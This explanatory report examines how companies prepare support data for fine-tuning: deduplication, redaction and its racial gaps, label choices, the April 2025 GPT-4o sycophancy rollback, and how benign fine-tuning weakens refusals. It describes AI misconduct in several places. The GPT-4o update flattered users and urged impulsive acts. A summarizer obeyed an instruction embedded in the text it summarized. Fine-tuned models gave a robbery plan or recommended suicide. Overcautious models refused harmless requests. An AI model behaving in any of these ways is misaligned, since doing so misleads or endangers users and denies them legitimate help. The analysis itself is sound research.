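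Semantic deduplication looks for texts or images with similar meanings. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes SemDeDup, a method for images. SemDeDup computes an embedding of each image and clusters the embeddings, so that it only has to compare images within a cluster. Images whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold count as duplicates. From each set of duplicates, SemDeDup keeps the image farthest from the center of the cluster, which is the least typical one. In earlier tests, keeping a random one worked about as well.

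The similarity threshold for duplicates and the rule for which copy to keep can both be value choices. Suppose one customer writes "The app logs me out" and another writes "The app logs me out when my screen reader is on". A strict threshold keeps both tickets. A looser one treats them as duplicates, and the rule then determines whether the mention of the screen reader survives. Keeping the least typical ticket would probably preserve it, while keeping the shortest would not.

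### When repetition matters

Suppose a company has 2,000 tickets, and 500 of them are near-identical reports of one fault. Deduplication leaves 1,501 tickets, only one of which describes the fault, so its share falls from 25% to 0.07%. The fault now appears in the fine-tuning data as often as any one-off question, so the model may suggest less likely causes to the next customer who has it. In a RAG system, the search can still find the remaining ticket, but the index no longer shows that 500 people had the problem.

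In other archives, keeping duplicates is harmful. Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 replies are the same stock text telling the customer to restart the device, and 12 explain what to do about an overheating battery. Each pass of fine-tuning trains the model on the stock text 1,400 times and on the battery instructions 12 times, so the assistant might tell someone with an overheating battery to restart the device. Keeping one copy of the stock reply raises the share of battery instructions from 0.6% to 2%. But the 1,400 customers may have written quite different messages, and removing duplicates based only on the replies would discard 1,399 of those messages.

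Repetition also encourages memorization, where a model reproduces parts of its training data word for word. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) tested a way to reduce this on emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. The emails are real company records, though they have long been public. Before fine-tuning, the researchers made each personal detail appear less often in the data without removing it completely. When prompted, the resulting model gave out about 81% fewer email addresses than a model trained on the unchanged emails. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 5.7%.

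A company can delete duplicates but keep a record of how many there were. FineWeb2 did this and found that texts that appeared only once, and those that appeared most often, failed its quality filters more often than average. It then repeated texts from the groups that failed less often, up to ten times each, in the training data. This "rehydration" generally improved the models.

Their weights would not suit a support archive. Ten copies of the fault report would raise its share to only 0.7%. On the web, a high count often means that sites have copied the same page, whereas 500 tickets about a fault usually mean 500 separate problems. A company would need to decide for itself how much weight to give the customers who reported them.

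### What the experiments measured

Experiments on deduplication use web collections and public fine-tuning sets, and they mostly measure accuracy. Slyman and colleagues trained one model to match images with captions on a web collection of about 375 million pairs, and another on half of that collection, selected with the deduplication method SemDeDup. On six standard tests, the second model scored at most 0.4 percentage points lower, so by this measure the removed half was unnecessary.

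The researchers also tested how well the models recognized people's occupations and similar roles in photographs. After deduplication, the average gap between masculine- and feminine-looking people grew from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points, and the largest gap for any role grew from 30.3 to 34.6. Gaps between age groups shrank slightly. For skin tone, the average gap grew but the largest one shrank. Deduplication had mixed effects on fairness, and the accuracy tests did not reveal them.

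Slyman and colleagues then changed only the rule for choosing which image to keep from each set of duplicates. They wrote descriptions of 110 kinds of people, combining age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Their software kept the image closest to the description that the images already kept had matched least. The largest gender gap fell to 29.8 points, slightly below its level with the full data, but the average gap between middle-aged and younger people rose from 6.3 to 7.5 points. The method can balance only the groups on its list, so someone has to decide which groups to include.

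For text, the benefit of deduplication depends on the material. FineWeb2 compared models trained on data from nine languages before and after deduplication. Deduplication generally improved the models, but the size of the effect varied widely between languages and had no visible connection with how much text each language has, so an English result is a poor guide to what will happen with a company's Turkish or Thai tickets.

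The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*. They fine-tuned a model with about seven billion weights on sets of 31,600 questions and answers in mathematics, programming and science. For each subject, they compared exact, fuzzy and no deduplication of the questions, with one, four or 16 answers per question from a stronger model.

With one answer per science question, models averaged 35.5 points on the tests when their training data wasn't deduplicated, 35.0 with exact deduplication and 34.2 with fuzzy deduplication. With 16 answers per question, the exact and fuzzy methods scored almost the same, at 36.2 and 36.1. Guha and colleagues saw no clear trend, and their final recipe used exact deduplication for mathematics and science and none for programming. These results are weak evidence against the fuzzy method, but they do show that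 removing more near-copies doesn't reliably help. The tests also can't detect the loss in the ticket example, because a mathematics problem doesn't become more urgent when more people ask it.

### The two errors of redaction

Redaction software usually combines patterns with a model. The patterns find details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers. Names have no fixed format, so the model predicts from the surrounding words whether a word is part of one. In a small test on résumés, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that patterns alone caught 88.9% of personal details but missed every name that was not known in advance, while Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, caught all the details.

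Longer records are harder to clear of names completely. If a tool catches 97% of names and a case file contains ten, it has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of catching them all, assuming that the misses are independent. About one file in four would still contain a name. Tools can do much worse. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a paper on race-blind charging decisions in criminal cases, Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases.

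The opposite error is to remove something that wasn't personal. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, tested redaction tools on hospital discharge notes. Of the items Presidio flagged, 39% were not personal details (a precision of 0.61). It scored 0.89 for how much clinical information survived, while all the other tools scored 0.98 or 0.99. The best tools were small language models fine-tuned on 1,000 notes. They caught 99% of personal details with a precision of 0.99 and ran more than a hundred times faster than the two largest models in the test.

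Whether a word is personal often depends on context. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) points out that in tutoring conversations, the same name can belong to a student, a public figure or a character in a word problem. In an airline's support tickets, "Jordan" might be a passenger or a destination. If the software masks every "Jordan", the assistant loses the information about which rules apply to flights to that country.

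A team can miss fewer personal details by accepting more unnecessary redaction, or the reverse. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free redaction model for uses including support transcripts and training data. Users can adjust it to catch more or to remove less. OpenAI (2026) warns in the model card that it may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that excess redaction can remove context needed for decisions. Choosing a setting is a value choice because it weighs harm to people whose names are missed against harm to every customer who asks about a destination that was masked.

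Privacy Filter also has a built-in policy on what counts as private. It looks for eight categories, including addresses, account numbers and dates that identify a private person. Changing those categories requires further fine-tuning, so a company that wants to hide employees' job titles, for example, can't just change a setting.

### Whose names the software misses

The study closest to ordinary company data is *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022). The researchers took 32 sentences from real customer-service chats at LivePerson, a company that sells messaging software. They replaced the names with blanks, as in "the order is under ___", filled the blanks with thousands of names, and ran the sentences through Presidio and the redaction services of Amazon and Google.

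The names came from public US records. The researchers assigned a first name to a racial or ethnic group if more than 75% of people with that name reported belonging to that group. The table shows the share of names each tool missed in two of the datasets. In the mortgage data, the two groups of names were about equally common in the population.

| First names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
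| Mortgage applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Mortgage applicants, White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York births, Asian and Pacific Islander | 21.3% | 43.6% | 22.0% |
| New York births, Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York births, Hispanic | 20.1% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| New York births, White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |

Google's tool missed 51.2% of the Asian and Pacific Islander first names from the mortgage data, compared with 18.6% of the White ones. Presidio's gap between the two groups on the same names was small and not statistically significant. On the New York names, Amazon's tool missed more White names than Asian and Pacific Islander ones. Results for one tool or list of names therefore don't necessarily apply to others.

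This is partly because some names look like ordinary words. Nearly all the Asian and Pacific Islander names with the highest miss rates in the mortgage data had two letters, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Across the datasets, the tools missed 42% of first names that have another meaning in English and 24% of those that don't. But Mansfield and colleagues found that, at nearly every name length, the tools still missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White or Hispanic ones.

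The tools did much better with full names. Among members of the US Congress, Google's tool missed 12.1% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 6.7% of names in the mostly White group. Customers in a chat often give only a first name, so the higher rates for first names alone are probably closer to how often the tools would have missed names in a support archive at the time.

A year later, Xiao, Pollard and colleagues ran a larger test on medical records (*In the Name of Fairness*, 2023). They inserted 16 sets of names into 100 templates made from real hospital discharge notes and tried nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes. Most tools showed significant gaps by race and by how common a name was. On average, they recognized rare White names better than more common Asian ones.

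The rule-based tool Philter performed almost equally across racial groups, but only 23% of what it flagged as names were names, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. A company could therefore meet a target for equal treatment with a tool that damages everyone's records.

The names in a redaction tool's training data affect how well it protects different groups. Xiao and colleagues reduced the gaps by fine-tuning two of the tools on clinical text containing a diverse set of names. For one of them, NeuroNER, the racial gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points, measured as the groups' average distance from the overall detection rate. When the researchers instead used only popular names in the same kind of text, the gap rose to 6.5 points and the tool missed more names overall.

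### Tests of newer tools

Language models now do much of this work, and they recognize common names almost perfectly. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. The best model, GPT-5-mini, found 99.6% of popular American first names but an average of 82% across five types of ambiguous names. Newer generations generally did better, and stronger models have come out since.

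The test was deliberately hard, and human volunteers recognized only about two thirds of a sample of the ambiguous names. The test also sorted names by spelling rather than by ethnic group, so it can't show whether the racial gaps of 2022 have closed.

Pham and colleagues found another weakness when they tested the instructions of Clio, the system Anthropic uses to summarize conversations with its model Claude while leaving out personal details. When the text included an innocent request to keep a certain word unchanged, the share of summaries that leaked an ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. The model had followed an instruction in the data it was summarizing. A customer who writes "please don't correct the spelling of my name" in a support message could cause the same mistake.

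Language and origin still matter in 2026. Zambare and colleagues put names, addresses and other details from several language communities into English-language notes. Models fine-tuned on notes with American details did substantially worse on these notes. Again, fine-tuning small models on varied details helped. OpenAI also warns that Privacy Filter may perform worse on text that isn't in English or uses a non-Latin script.

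None of these studies repeated the LivePerson test with current versions of the same three tools, so a company that uses one of the tools can't tell from them whether Google's 2022 gap persists. It could run its own version of the test with little effort by putting names typical of its customers into a few dozen of its own sentences.

### Training on masked text

Researchers have paid much less attention to how redaction affects the finished model than to how accurate the redaction is. *Redacting Personal Data* leaves for future work whether placeholders change the quality of a model's answers. At AFIR, masking improved the assistant's drafts, but the assistant was a RAG system, so the result may not apply to fine-tuned models.

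Fine-tuning makes every part of a training reply more probable, including the placeholders that replace personal details. If the replies begin "Dear [NAME]", the model may greet real customers that way. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models learn the placeholders in redacted text, and compares training on that text with training on text that has invented names instead.

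Placeholders can also hide who did what. "Maria told Ahmed that Priya's login had expired" becomes "[NAME] told [NAME] that [NAME]'s login had expired". Numbering the people would keep the sentence clear without identifying anyone. Invented names would too, but someone has to choose them. Faker, a program that Zambare and colleagues used to generate invented personal details, produces American ones by default. A company that accepted this setting would replace all its customers' names with American ones.

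The loss is more serious when the software masks the reason for a decision. Suppose a customer gives a date of birth, and an employee replies that the customer qualifies for the senior fare. If the software replaces the date with a standard placeholder, the training pair shows only that there was a date, not why the customer got the discount. A model trained on enough such pairs might grant the fare without checking anyone's age. Replacing the date with "customer is over 65" would keep the reason and still protect most of the customer's privacy.

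The order of the steps also matters. "This is Amira, order 4471 never arrived" and "This is Tom, order 9020 never arrived" become identical once software masks the names and numbers, and exact deduplication then removes one. A company that redacts first can therefore lose the count of its most common complaint, even though exact deduplication is the most cautious method.

Masking names also doesn't hide which group a person belongs to. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on clinical notes could still infer patients' race from other details in the notes after every explicit mention of it had been removed. In support messages, dialect, neighborhood or the product a customer bought might reveal the customer's group. A model can therefore still learn to answer some groups differently, and the people checking it no longer have the names that might have helped them notice.

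## Who decides what counts as a good answer?

After a company filters and masks its records, someone still has to mark which replies the model should imitate. The company's database rarely shows whether a reply solved the customer's problem, so the team labels replies using a stand-in, such as a closed ticket or a thumbs-up. The choice of stand-in determines which kinds of replies the model learns to give, but this choice is easy to overlook when the label has a reassuring name such as "resolved".

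### Closed tickets and past decisions

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges for its AI agent Fin by the "outcome". As Sher explains in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat*, one kind of outcome is a "confirmed resolution", where the customer says that the answer helped. Another is an "assumed resolution", where the customer leaves without asking for more help. Some customers who leave have what they need, but others may have given up.

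An Intercom client complained in a forum post, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), that many of its conversations counted as "assumed resolved" were not resolved. The client linked the problem to complex or personal questions but gave no figures. Two months later, Intercom announced in *Follow-Up for Email* (2026) that Fin would email customers who go quiet to check whether it had solved their problem.

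Intercom defines "resolved" for billing and reporting. A company that later picks training examples from its "resolved" conversations would also adopt that definition as its standard for a good answer. If the forum complaint is typical, the wrong labels would cluster in difficult cases, where customers most need a good reply.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at Nubank, a financial company. Nubank tracks the share of requests that customers settle without a human employee, and how satisfied customers are right after the conversation. The two measures usually conflict, because a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to its staff. Nubank's card-delivery agent nevertheless improved on both, beating earlier versions by 29 percentage points on the first measure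 and 37 on the second. Still, training on the first measure alone would discourage a model from handing anyone over, and training on the second alone could encourage it to hand over every difficult case. The company has to make a value choice about how many customers should reach a person, because neither measure can determine the right number.

Companies have many past decisions, which makes them tempting to use as labels. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, point out that hiring algorithms learn to predict earlier hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which are affected by racial and gender bias. A model that reproduced those decisions or ratings perfectly would score 100% for accuracy while repeating the bias.

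### Medical costs as a label for illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for special care programs, which give people with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The developers had deliberately left race out of the data.

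Cost seemed a reasonable label at first. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and one purpose of the programs is to save money. The algorithm also predicted costs about equally well for the Black and White patients in the study. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust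 of the health system. Whatever the reasons, the algorithm scored people who received less care as healthier.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

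They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each one scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

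All three algorithms were reasonably good at finding expensive patients and sick patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little reason to reject any of them. But changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. Together with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same kind of input data and the same training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

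Human review had corrected much less. Doctors could use their own judgment about whom to enroll, and 19.2% of the patients in the program were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

This algorithm predicted a number from insurance claims, so the percentages don't carry over to language models trained on support tickets, but the mechanism could. If a support team judged how serious a problem was by how often the customer got in touch, it would underrate the problems of people who find it hard to call or write. Choosing to predict cost was partly a plain error, since the program was meant to find people with complex health needs and the health records showed that cost didn't match those needs. Choosing whether to predict avoidable costs or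 chronic conditions is more of a value choice, because it depends on whether the program should mainly prevent emergencies or help the people with the most illness.

A team may not need millions of records to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a tool called AEquity to the same health-cost problem and identified the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patient records.

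### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers to a prompt, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The weight given to each signal also affects which answer scores highest. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the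 honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal has less than two thirds of the weight, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar shift in one of its updates. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

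OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems, but none of the tests required before a launch measured it. The company chose the positive results over the experts' impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

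The user trial was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such trials, so an answer that pleased people could score well in both training and the trial. A company has the same problem if it uses customer satisfaction both to select training examples and to judge the finished assistant.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the evidence is an expert's impression. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction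 heavily.

OpenAI published its explanation within days and called it an early assessment. Because several changes happened at once, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots designed to be engaging, gives more specific reasons for caution. The developers found that users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The developers decided against training directly on predicted clicks and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

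Both cases come from developers with huge numbers of users. A company might instead keep only the few thousand conversations that got a thumbs-up and fine-tune on those. If its customers behave like the chatbot users, it would lose many exchanges in which an employee asked a sensible question before answering.

### What a majority vote does to disagreement

Some companies pay people to label replies instead of relying on clicks. Usually several annotators judge each item and the majority decides. This works well against careless mistakes, since three people are unlikely to misread a sentence in the same way. But when annotators have read the sentence correctly and still disagree about it, the majority vote discards the minority's judgment as if it were a mistake.

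Suppose 20% of a company's customers find a phrase offensive, and the company draws five annotators at random from the same population. If the majority decides the label, the phrase is marked offensive only when at least three annotators object. The probability of that is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 6%. At least one annotator will object about 67% of the time, so in about 61% of draws the training data labels the phrase acceptable even though one or two annotators objected.

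Hiring more annotators makes a majority vote more likely to hide a minority's view. If a fifth of people find a phrase offensive, a majority of 11 randomly chosen annotators will call it offensive only about 1% of the time. A larger vote measures the majority's view more precisely, but the company may want to know whether a fifth of its customers would take offense.

Real annotators are rarely a random sample of customers. If the 20% are mostly older people and the annotators are all in their twenties, there may be no objections. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically favors the views of Western, White men. Whose views it favors depends on who does the labeling, and in a company they could just as well be those of one support office.

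### One standard or several

There is a good case for a single standard, because customers in the same situation should get the same answer from support. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days, an annotator who would allow 60 is wrong about the policy, and training a model on both answers would make its replies inconsistent.

Vague instructions also cause much of the disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labeled texts from 14 political science studies using written instructions. On one task, their agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases.

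Researchers who want to preserve disagreement reply that clearer instructions can't remove all of it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes this argument, which goes back at least to Aroyo and Welty. They held that annotators often disagree because a text is ambiguous. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later showed for one language task that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Annotators' beliefs and identities can also shape how they judge offensive language.

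*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how ways of handling disagreement between raters affect fine-tuning. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

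The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of modest size on the toxicity ratings. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, by 0.158 when they took the majority's rating, and by 0.039 when they used only answers on which all raters agreed.

Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it provides more training data, since the other methods combine or discard ratings. This is especially likely in the comparison with the full-agreement method, because raters agreed on so few answers. But averaging did clearly better than majority vote, even though both leave one rating per answer. An average of "strongly toxic", "fine" and "fine" falls somewhere in between, whereas the majority rating is "fine".

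Ali and colleagues also found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings, which suggests that a thumbs-up button loses useful information. These results come from public research data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the finished models and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it used a single standard of toxicity even though the experiment was about preserving several standards.

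Clearer instructions can resolve a disagreement between annotators or merely hide it. A rule that employees may never promise a delivery date resolves a disagreement about policy. A rule that "calm down" isn't offensive will also make annotators agree, but customers who dislike the phrase will still dislike it. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

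A company can therefore use one standard for facts and policy and keep the separate ratings for matters such as tone and offense. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a way to use these ratings by grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group its own label for a text. Someone still has to decide what the assistant should write when the groups differ, but can at least see the disagreement.

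### Labels from language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 social science papers on the practice, and 85 of them recommended it for at least some purposes. More than half of those 85 did not discuss checking the model's labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested the consequences by having 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Compared with the results from human labels, the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and small models in half. Usually the error was missing a real difference. But for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no difference, someone could make one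 look statistically significant by choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings. A manager who asks a model which complaints are "justified" and then compares two branches could get either kind of wrong result, intentionally or not.

Studies differ on how much the wording of the prompt matters. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for how well the model performed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a single prompt about investors without changing its meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions, while using synonyms shifted them by only about 3. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that labels were unstable under equivalent prompts, especially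 for tasks that require interpretation. These results are compatible because wording can matter little on average across 37 tasks but a great deal in one of them. The average is therefore of little use to a company, which usually has only one task.

Newer models look better in the work by Nakamura and colleagues, who had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label the same political texts with the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the three human labelers agreed most, agreement among the humans averaged 0.61, and all the models except the oldest had agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the humans fell to 0.28, and these models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. Paid online workers agreed with the three labelers considerably less than the models did.

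The models also disagreed much more on texts that the human labelers had disagreed on, and small changes to the prompt affected most models more on those texts. This may explain part of the instability in the other studies. The human standard was fairly low, however, because the three labelers were doctoral students who had no training for the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably agree more.

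Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label the data and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. This makes good use of reviewers' time, but agreement among models has the same limit as a majority vote. If all 13 models accept a phrase that a fifth of customers find offensive, no reviewer will see it. The models might also share a mistaken habit, such as one learned from years of wrong refunds. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, and some reviewers should come from the groups whose reactions are in question.

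The prompt belongs with the labels because it contains the standard the model applied. The model's version belongs there too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that commercial models can change without notice, so a company that labels half its archive in March and the other half in June may apply two standards without knowing it.

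At Nubank, human graders must reach a minimum level of agreement before the company trusts a model to grade its support agents. Gupta and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the chance agreement. They treat values above 0.8 as grounds for confidence. The correction matters when most replies are good. If two graders each approve 90% of replies, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, because they often disagree about which replies are bad.

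## How can harmless-looking training examples change a model's behavior?

A fine-tuning set of support tickets contains nothing about robbing banks, but training on it can change how a model responds when someone asks how to rob one. The same weights produce every answer, so making a friendly reply about late parcels more likely can also affect replies on other subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong or harmful answers about one subject can also make a model give malicious answers about many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Nearly all the evidence comes from public or artificial fine-tuning sets rather than company records.

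### Ordinary instructions can weaken refusals

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. In 2023, researchers found that later fine-tuning could undo part of this training even if nobody intended it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount this finding in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* and report the same result for two other models, both small. After fine-tuning on either collection, these models fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests.

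In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless public datasets. They sent each version 288 harmful requests and measured the share it carried out. They treated a rise of at least 10 percentage points as weakened refusal, and found it in 84 of the 138 versions.

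The table covers seven of the models, each trained three times on 1,600 examples from each dataset. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Training data | Content | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
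| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on mathematics problems, but after the same amount of training on Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. When the researchers adjusted all the weights of two models instead of using LoRA, the versions trained on instructions complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests.

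Support conversations probably resemble Alpaca more than an exam, since someone asks for something and usually gets help. A small archive isn't necessarily safer. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, the typical rise in harmful answers was 9 points after 200 examples and 22 points by the end.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make this distinction from the numbers each original model computes while reading a request, then applied the same classifiers to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that carried out 91.7% of the harmful requests.

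The change appeared slightly later, at the last point before the model starts its answer. Harmful requests had become more similar to harmless ones there, and in versions with weakened refusals the classifiers typically missed 39% of them. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly damages the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it, although a classifier can't show that the model uses the information it detects. A company that asks its assistant to label requests as harmful or harmless may therefore learn little about which ones the assistant will refuse.

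The subject of the training data is only a rough guide to the risk. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same school mathematics problems made two models substantially less safe. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals in the other study. The results probably conflict because the researchers trained or tested the model differently.

Chance also affects how a model behaves after training. Each training run uses a random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of the examples. Cao and colleagues found gaps of up to 26 points between runs that differed only in the seed. Even if a company retrains on the same dataset, its earlier safety results may not apply to the new model.

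Medical models that have already been released show similarly mixed results. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, two medical models scored lower than the general-purpose Qwen3 models they were built from. The smaller one's score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models became less safe, while a fourth, UltraMedical, became consistently safer. Specializing a model in medicine doesn't necessarily make it less safe, but developers can't assume it will stay as safe as it was.

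### Refusals in company data

A company's archive also contains refusals. An employee may decline to tell a caller where their former partner now lives, and an old chatbot may have answered hundreds of messages with "Sorry, I can't help with that." A filter for unhelpful replies could remove both. Selecting conversations by thumbs-up clicks could do the same, because customers have little reason to reward a refusal. The model would then be trained only on examples in which someone fulfilled the request.

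*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI built for internal use. Its developers filtered refusals and safety-related questions out of its training data, then rewarded it for answering every request. In tests, 7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as three times its original level.

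Dropping refusals from a few thousand tickets is much milder, since the company starts with a safety-trained model and doesn't reward it for answering everything. But the OpenAI model shows that removing refusals can do more than make a model more likely to help.

Keeping every refusal also causes problems. If the archive pairs alarming words with a stock apology, a model can learn to refuse requests because they contain those words. A bank's assistant might then refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen payment. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

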